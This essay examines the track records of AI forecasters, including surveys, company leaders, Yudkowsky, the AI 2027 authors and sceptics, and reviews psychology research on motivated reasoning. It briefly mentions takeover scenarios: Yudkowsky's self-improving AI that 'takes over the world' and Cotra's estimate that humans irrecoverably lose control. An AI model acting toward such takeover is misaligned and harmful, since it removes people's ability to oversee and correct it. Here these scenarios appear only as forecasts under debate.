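The panel's other results look like further cases of experts underestimating AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

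A reader cautioned in the comments that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but three different ones between them. So the best score had risen from one to five, while the number of problems solved by any AI had risen only from three to five.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon was then an hour and a half, and the three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed.

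Scoring forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates how far people underestimated AI, because a forecast for December can prove too low as early as May but can't prove too high until December is over. AI Digest's survey avoids this problem because all its deadlines had passed. Its respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

The review that Todd published in October 2026 includes many forecasts whose deadlines were still to come. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. Mostly, he thinks, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only a little. (*AI 2027* was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.)

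Todd is an advocate who chose which forecasts to discuss, and the conclusion supports his position. But much of his evidence is forecasts with recorded dates and published scores, and he is open about his own mistakes. His ranking of the groups also has exceptions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

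Todd says his own forecasts were better than most. He predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in every group, but he gives the actual score at the end of 2025 as 53%. That is higher than the institute's 33%, perhaps because the test's problems change over time. AI had also passed his FrontierMath forecast a year early. AI's score in September 2026 is harder to compare with that forecast, because a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

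Todd earned his high rank on these questions, so it would be wrong to accuse him of overplacement. But when nearly every result is higher than forecast, the people with the highest forecasts score best whether or not they understand the subject. The tournament's climate questions show how high forecasts score when a technology disappoints. To tell insight from optimism, we would need forecasters who predicted more progress than others where AI advanced quickly and less where it didn't.

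Todd's explanation of his errors suggests some understanding. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He had also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as the same amount of progress, although getting from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as getting from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

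### Revenue, jobs and growth

Revenue growth weakens the case of sceptics, who often accept that AI will do well on tests but doubt that this will matter much outside them. AI Digest's respondents expected the three companies' revenue to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the real figure was almost double that. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, whereas Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even someone who knew the higher figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold.

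Superforecasters' predictions were too low again in 2026. They expected revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd reports that it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own revenue forecast may have been too high. His median for the leading companies was $225 billion by December, though he expects the result to fall inside his range.

High revenue shows that people will pay for AI, but companies can buy a lot of it before it changes GDP or employment. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on either by now, and that there hasn't been one. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

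Advocates such as Todd were therefore right about the economy so far, but sceptics made the same forecast, so it favours neither side. The forecast was also easy to get right, because things that move slowly can usually be predicted by assuming no change. The two sides disagree about what will happen to growth and jobs once AI can do most kinds of work, and none of the scored forecasts covers that period.

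AI Digest's respondents did overestimate one social effect. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Some had thought job losses would alarm people. Epoch AI concedes in its analysis that this looks a bit like an example of economists' common complaint that technologists overrate the importance of their technology. By Todd's figures, however, most of the expert panel underestimated the use of AI at work. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

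Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, set herself a test that separates mathematics from practical work. In January 2026 she chose five areas and named two tasks in each, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, reports how these forecasts stood in August, which she assessed with help from two AI models.

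Her easier task for AI in mathematics was to solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and in July several AI systems got full marks. The harder one was to write a paper good enough for a top journal. AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but people told her it couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper alone, so she called the outcome ambiguous. In logistics, the easier task was to organise a child's birthday party with about 20 guests, and she found no clear example of an AI doing it. The harder one, a wedding for 100 guests, was still far off.

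Cotra's probabilities imply that AI should accomplish about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, four of the easier ones and one of the harder ones. By August it had clearly accomplished two, and a few others were arguable. These results show no sign of overconfidence so far, even though she thinks AI is reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted.

A question about driverless taxis will test the experts' forecasts of AI's practical effects. Driverless taxis provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the panel's median expert expected them to provide 7.3% in 2027. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he expected 2.2% because he gave more weight to factories, regulators and the need to start again in each new city. He compared AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

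## Track records of prominent advocates and sceptics

Critics who accuse advocates of overconfidence usually have a few famous people in mind rather than the hundreds who fill in surveys. A famous person's forecasts are like a medical case report, which describes one patient whom somebody found remarkable enough to write up. A case report can show that a drug sometimes causes a rash, but not how often, because nobody writes up the patients who don't get one.

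How a forecast failed also matters. A forecast is late if the event happened after the deadline, and wrong if the event still hasn't happened. Wrong forecasts can become late ones, so the verdicts here are as of December 2026. Lateness is a serious fault in a debate about timing, though Tetlock's experts often used it as an excuse.

### Early forecasts of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. About sixty years later, they still cannot. In 1958, he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 29 years after that deadline.

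People often cite Simon as evidence that AI researchers always promise too much. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for better evidence by collecting 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. In 2012 they reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably and were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". If that were right, it would count against anyone who claims special insight into the date, including sceptics.

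AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns that a comparison of experts' and laypeople's predictions is in doubt because of errors in the analysis. Even a correct comparison would be weak evidence, since laypeople may get their dates from experts. The disagreement among the predictions is harder to dismiss, because they span about a century and many must therefore be wrong by decades. Their average could still be informative.

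AI Impacts also examined two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they predict AI will arrive shortly before they are likely to die. Any such tendency probably has little effect on their predictions. The second is that AI is always 20 or 30 years away. AI Impacts found weak evidence that predictions cluster around 20 years, but little sign that a bias causes this. The second joke is now out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that over five years, forecasts using several methods moved from the middle of the century towards the near future. Because the predicted dates moved earlier, the forecasters were at least responding to something rather than repeating the same interval.

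### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that became MIRI, has probably spent longer than anyone else arguing that AI could kill everyone. By 2022 he was virtually certain that it would. Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that newcomers gave this estimate too much weight, because Yudkowsky had a mixed record and tended to express dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few percent, which he called extremely high, and he acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him.

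Two of his six examples have clear outcomes. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that would surpass humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither has happened, and the team's technical work from that time has had little obvious use since.

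The third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team with a few deep insights writes a program that needs little computing power, improves itself and soon takes over the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data. AI has since needed enormous amounts of both, so Hanson was closer on this point. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky thought the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. This summary is harsher than the quotation in Garfinkel's footnote, where Yudkowsky says such a rate "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process.

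The other three examples count against Yudkowsky only if one agrees with Garfinkel. He thinks that Yudkowsky's early arguments for doom had large gaps, that a later argument based on a theorem about rational choice proves little about how AI will behave, and that Yudkowsky hasn't publicly come to terms with his mistakes. Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel reads this as regret for ignoring the danger of AI, not for forecasting badly.

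Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a full review of Yudkowsky's record would surely look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky is widely respected and often draws attention to his own successes. That is a reasonable response to Yudkowsky's selective list, but the examples the two men chose don't show how accurate Yudkowsky's predictions have been overall.

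A perfectly calibrated person who makes 40 unrelated forecasts with 90% confidence has a 58% chance of getting at least four wrong, so a critic can usually find four failures to cite. With only ten such forecasts, the chance would be about 1%, so we could fairly call someone who got four of ten wrong overconfident. Nobody has counted Yudkowsky's forecasts, so we don't know which case is closer to his.

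The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people without a mixed record have mostly avoided making big claims at all. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for that and then take his picture of the world seriously. For example, suppose a research project is valuable only if certain claims are true, and Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely while everyone else thinks it 10% likely. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight:

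0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The project then looks about twice as good as if she had ignored him. Ngo argued that a factor of two rarely matters in this kind of funding, where everything else is so uncertain.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that it matters a lot when probabilities are extreme. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity helps in only one future in 10,000. For someone who puts the risk from AI below 50%, preventing the pandemic helps in more than half of futures.

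In their replies, Ngo is addressing whose ideas deserve attention, and Shah which estimates to trust. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read him, but it is not evidence that his probabilities are accurate.

Yudkowsky has also had successes. He took advanced AI seriously long before most people did, and Garfinkel concedes that some of his views in the 2008 debate were more reasonable than Hanson's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks public predictions, credits him with a hit for the Olympiad gold medal, on which he had disagreed with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. But in 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 16% or more, which is not a prediction that it would happen. Christiano put it at about 8%. At 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano (lower is better). He was also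 far less wrong than the superforecasters, and he was not at all dogmatic on this question.

### What company leaders said would happen

Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months, by March 2026, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

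After the first deadline passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but nobody seriously claimed that the figure for the whole industry was near 90%. Amodei instead said that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed even that narrower claim.

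Anthropic soon met Amodei's forecast for AI-written code, or came close. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that the head of the company's coding tool had written no code for over two months. That January, Fortune (2026) judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic, but put AI's share of code at about 20% to 40% in most other businesses. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, in a securities filing, had put its own share for September at over 90%. The forecast was therefore at most a year late for Anthropic and, on the latest figures, wrong for code in general. Amodei had originally referred to all code, and he narrowed the claim only after the deadline.

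His larger forecast is still unresolved. At Davos in January 2025 he said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected AI to match Nobel prize winners in most disciplines by "late 2026 or early 2027".

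Ryan Greenblatt made this second statement testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He proposed to call it false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do AI research without human help or automate most other remote work. He took Anthropic to mean a chance of about 50%, and his own estimate was 6%. Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not the forecast comes true, while his will be 0.004 if it fails and 0.88 if it comes true.

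Greenblatt also calculated that, if Anthropic was right, AI should have made the company's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an April survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in coding, which is ahead of that schedule. It also cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI had sped up research labour as a whole by only 1.7 times, which is well behind it. The staff survey is less trustworthy than Greenblatt's estimate, because programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speedup.

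Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. That did not happen, and in January 2026 Cotra was still listing things AI could not do, such as organise a child's birthday party or play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. Musk also put the chance that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. This is the clearest sign of overprecision among the leaders' claims, because it leaves almost no room for error on a question with no agreed test.

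Altman was more careful, writing in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. An agent is an AI that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as a miss. That seems a bit harsh, because by September 2025 coding agents were earning Anthropic money at an annual rate of over $500 million, though agents for general office work struggled to find users. But a forecast that something "may" happen can hardly fail, so Altman deserves little credit or blame for it.

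Geoffrey Hinton made his best-known forecast in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, since the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and there is still a shortage.

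Hinton made a claim about performance and gave advice about jobs, and the number of radiologists is evidence only about the advice. The advice was wrong, and would have made the shortage worse if medical schools had followed it. He assumed that a machine that reads scans better would replace the people who read them, but radiologists also do other work, and hospitals can use faster reading to order more scans. An expert on neural networks has no special knowledge of how hospitals work, and from the experiments on expertise we would expect this sort of mistake from someone outside his own subject.

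| Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, wrong elsewhere on the latest figures |
| Amodei | AI is better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |
| Musk | AI is smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk | AI is smarter than all humans combined | 2030 | Open |
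| Altman | Agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Partly right, in programming |
| Altman | AGI will "probably" exist | January 2029 | Open |
| Hinton | Radiologists are no longer worth training | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong |

Todd writes that over the past 18 months, people would have done well to assume that whatever AI company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This rule of thumb multiplies the promised wait by one to three. Anthropic's statement of March 2025 gave about two years for Nobel-level AI, so the rule would put it between early 2027 and early 2031.

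The rule's weakness is that it comes from a period of unusually fast progress, and mostly from predictions that eventually came true. Three times the period Simon allowed in his 1965 forecast has already passed without it coming true. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is small for a ten-year forecast but large for a two-year one.

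### *AI 2027* and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes many more checkable claims than any company leader has made. In its scenario, clumsy agents appear in 2025, and AI takes over more and more coding in 2026 and all of it in 2027. By the end of 2027, AI has improved itself into a superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, already had one success. In 2021 he wrote a story about the years up to 2026, which Alexander later called "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander was by then his co-author and so not an independent judge, but the story also impressed OpenAI enough that it hired Kokotajlo a year later.

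The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (the mode). Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were later because they thought it might also take decades. Newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated the delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects to this comparison but concedes that the medians had not been reported very prominently.

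In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario by comparing its pace with that of real events. The table gives some of their results and a later revenue figure from Todd.

| | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
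| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Their headline figure of 65% is an average over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%. They chose the less flattering method because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they thought would otherwise count for too much.

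By August 2026 they put the pace at 70% to 90%. The two grades aren't quite comparable, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the worst. They also admit several misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and public concern about AI, at least in the chosen poll, had not grown as predicted. They call the prediction about public concern their biggest error.

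They have changed their predicted dates for AGI a lot. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
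| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that makes human programmers unnecessary from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August his median was November 2027. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AGI, as they define it, will arrive before 2028.

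Lifland's median date for AGI moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly to the evidence. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence will still revise her forecast, but she shouldn't be able to guess the direction of the next revision, because if she could, she would make it now. One reason for Lifland's slow reaction is that in 2021 he assumed that people who work on AI are selected for expecting AGI early, and he discounted their dates accordingly. Critics use the same selection argument against advocates. Lifland later said that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, although we can't know whether his dates for AGI were too late until it arrives.

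Kokotajlo's ranges look more like overprecision. In August 2026 his 80% range for the AI programmer ran only from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland, who had the same evidence, gave June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo said he was slightly more confident than before because three calculation methods had given nearly the same date. But all three used the same underlying model and inputs that the authors had chosen, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views.

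Within three months, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, an outcome that had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If the estimate is about right, the model's forecast was overconfident and too low. An advocate can evidently be overconfident and still too cautious about AI, like Ana in the invented example.

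### Cotra's marks for herself

Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024 and scored them a year later on Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, on which OpenAI's o3 made a sudden jump a week after she answered. She greatly underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the three companies reached $30.5 billion.

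Cotra noticed that her errors were the opposite of those people usually attribute to AI forecasts, which are said to underrate test scores and overrate practical use. She first blamed her low dollar forecast on misreading the question, but then realised that she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was too low, by the growth she expected. With the higher figure a friend gave her, she would have predicted about $24 billion, still too low but much closer. An outside grader could not have separated her bad judgement from the bad data, because only Cotra knew how she had arrived at the number.

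She predicted revenue of $110 billion for December 2026, with a 60% chance that it would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July. Her middle estimate will therefore probably be too low again, but her range looks wide enough. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would do nearly all AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of AI. She published these figures partly because some people assume that anyone who worries about AI must expect disaster within minutes.

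Cotra's record-keeping is a good example to follow, but her results are a poor guide to how advocates in general perform, because forecasters who expect to look bad have less reason to publish their scores. Aschenbrenner left the scoring of his predictions to others. A mid-2026 scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum lists three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade away.

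### Sceptics' failed forecasts

Fewer sceptics than advocates give deadlines. Gizmodo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, compared the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis". Neither remark can be proved wrong by a certain date, so neither can give its speaker a bad track record.

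Marcus has been more willing to commit himself. Todd writes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee how far AI would get in mathematics, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus gave no probability, but people don't call something a fantasy if they think it has a one-in-five chance. If he meant 2%, his Brier score is 0.96. This was as bad a miss as Musk's, and Marcus also made it in public, on a subject in which he presents himself as an expert.

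In 2024, however, he offered to bet Musk a million dollars that AI would not be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, and he would have won. He "highly" doubts that AGI will arrive within three years, but he has also said "I can't absolutely promise you it won't happen in 10", according to the newsletter *AI Forecasting*. He was much too sure about mathematics but is fairly open-minded about AGI, so quoting only one of these remarks would give a false picture of him.

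Hanson did well on computing power in the 2008 debate, but he also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people type in facts and rules. Garfinkel calls Cyc a clear dead end. Alexander's examples of Pinker's doubts also bear on the record of sceptics, but the same caution applies because an opponent chose them.

A comparison of advocates and sceptics should leave out forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed, because until then events can only prove advocates right and sceptics wrong.

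### How to draw a fair sample

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and only one had come true. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are bold and therefore fail more often, so this record is less damning than it sounds. Nearly all of the site's eleven forecasts are predictions that AI will achieve something, so it would not reveal much about sceptics however long it ran.

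The State of AI Report is a better model. This annual review makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades all of them in the following edition, so the failures can't be left out. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. But the predictions carry no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate doesn't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. Their calibration would be excellent if they gave each prediction an even chance, but terrible if they were 90% sure of each.

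To compare advocates with sceptics, a researcher should choose people without looking at how their forecasts turned out. This is hard because a lucky forecast can make someone famous. Kokotajlo's 2021 story helped him get a job at OpenAI. If the researcher picks people who are famous today and counts the forecasts that made them famous, they will look like better forecasters than they are. Their later forecasts will tend to be less accurate, just as people with very high test scores tend to score closer to the average on a retest. The researcher could instead take everyone whom a few newspapers quoted on the future of AI in, say, 2023, and count only the forecasts they made afterwards.

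She should then collect every statement by those people that has a deadline and a checkable outcome, including the dull ones. Assistants who don't know the speaker's name or the outcome should turn words into probabilities by a rule fixed in advance. The rule has to cover "pure fantasy" as well as "completely obvious", and the choice of rule can determine the result. If we count Altman's forecast about agents as a complete miss, its Brier score is 0.16 if "may" means 40% and 0.81 if it means 90%.

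Other assistants should grade the outcomes at the deadline and again two years later, to separate forecasts that came true late from those that were wrong. Forecasts that depend on the same event should count as one, or a single surprise in mathematics would spoil the record of every sceptic in the sample. With about twenty separate events for each person, the researcher could begin to draw conclusions about individuals. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses, so for most prominent people on either side the researcher would have to start collecting forecasts now and wait for the outcomes.

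## Whether belief about AI works as a group identity

A poor track record can show that someone was too confident, but not why. One possible social reason is that people who argue about AI for a living often have friends and colleagues who agree with them, and they could lose some of those relationships if they changed their minds. Psychologists use the term identity-protective cognition for judging evidence in a way that protects beliefs that mark membership of a group. It could make both advocates and sceptics overconfident, because they would see support for their own side in evidence that doesn't provide it.

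### Skin cream and gun control

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks it can make sense for an individual to believe what his group believes. Someone who is wrong about climate change isn't harmed by the mistake, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. But if he disagrees with everyone he knows, he may lose their trust and perhaps some work. Good reasoners feel the same pressure as everyone else, and they are better at finding evidence for what their friends believe.

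Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this on 1,111 American adults in 2013, as reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They measured each person's numeracy, or skill with numbers, then had participants read about a trial of a new skin cream and look at a table of four numbers. Suppose 200 of the patients who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 of those who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. (These numbers are invented, but they mislead in the same way.) The cream did more harm than good, because 71% of the treated patients got better, compared with 83% of the untreated ones. But it seems to work if you compare only the raw counts, because 200 is much larger than 80 and also larger than 100.

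Other participants saw the same table presented as a study of cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime falling or rising instead of rashes getting better or worse. Kahan's team swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer sometimes suited liberals and sometimes conservatives.

The problem stumped 59% of participants. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% solved the skin cream version, but only 57% solved the gun ban version. Politics made no real difference to the answers about skin cream. On the gun ban, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, and the gap was 45 points for people with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people did the full calculation only when their first impression was unwelcome.

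The experiment became famous for the 20-point difference between those two gaps, which suggests that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. That difference is also the least certain part of the result, with a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points.

### Replications and a rival explanation

Later researchers have struggled to reproduce it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a similar problem about immigration. Participants again did worse when the data went against their politics, but the more numerate ones were no more polarized than the rest. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper on Kahan's theory, lists several other studies that didn't find the effect. One of them is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers published their plan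 before collecting data. Defenders of the original result have questioned whether some of the attempts followed the original study closely enough. A guest post published by Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), raised this doubt about one of them.

Kahan himself thinks the effect is rare, because few factual questions become signs of group membership. For example, Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement on a wide range of scientific issues that people assume are political, and good reasoners tended to hold more pro-science beliefs. The evidence that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves is therefore weak, and it would be unfair to assume that advocates are especially good at it just because many of them are clever.

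A more basic problem is that experiments like Kahan's change more than one thing at once, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. When the researchers swap the column headings, a result that pleased the reader now both annoys her and contradicts what she already believed. The notes to a podcast interview with Ben Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe?*, suggest that the cause may be "plain old boring prior beliefs".

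Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that gun bans reduce crime, and she expects a study to find whatever is true. She glances at the table and gets the impression that crime rose. She knows that her first impressions of such tables are right only 70% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the table really shows a fall in crime is:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

She wrongly answers that crime fell. A reader who thought bans only 20% likely to reduce crime would put the same chance at about 10% and answer correctly. These two readers disagree along political lines although neither cares what her friends think. Prior beliefs could even explain Kahan's result for numerate people, who would check the sums when an answer surprised them and would be able to get them right.

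This doesn't fully excuse the first reader, who could have done the division. Her 80% may also have come from her friends. If ten friends got their opinion from the same article, she has one piece of evidence and may be counting it ten times.

The same ambiguity affects arguments about AI. When a lab announces a remarkable test score, an advocate may accept it at once while a sceptic asks whether the test questions leaked into the training data. We can't tell from their reactions alone whether each is protecting a group or is simply more suspicious of surprising news.

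### People who reject a scientific consensus

Other research compares what people know about a scientific issue with what they think they know. In 2022 Nicholas Light and colleagues reported that, on a range of issues, the strongest opponents of the scientific consensus tended to know the least and to think they knew the most. A related paper, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, extends the point to people with strong attitudes either for or against science.

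Not all the evidence links feeling knowledgeable with rejecting what scientists say. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who felt they knew more were more likely to accept that such food is safe and that humans are warming the climate. Somewhat oddly, people who actually knew more about global warming were less likely to accept that humans cause it.

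The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and two colleagues tested 4,181 American adults in eight studies and found that people who believed conspiracy theories overestimated how well they had done on unrelated tests of numeracy and perception. Low scorers tend to overrate themselves anyway, but according to *Overconfidently conspiratorial*, the result held after the researchers accounted for actual scores. Narcissism and a need to feel unique didn't explain it either. Ars Technica's *Conspiracy theorists don’t realize they’re on the fringe* (2025) presents overconfidence as an alternative to the usual explanation, that people believe such theories because they want to.

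Pennycook was more surprised that conspiracy believers overestimated how many people agreed with them by more than a factor of four, though a majority shared their beliefs only 12% of the time. The samples came from online platforms, and PsyPost's *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities* notes that the most committed believers may avoid university research, so the true pattern could be stronger.

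Advocates of transformative AI hold a dramatic belief that many experts reject, but these findings can't simply be applied to them, because Light's method needs a settled consensus and there isn't one on AI. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying the 80% and 25% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039.

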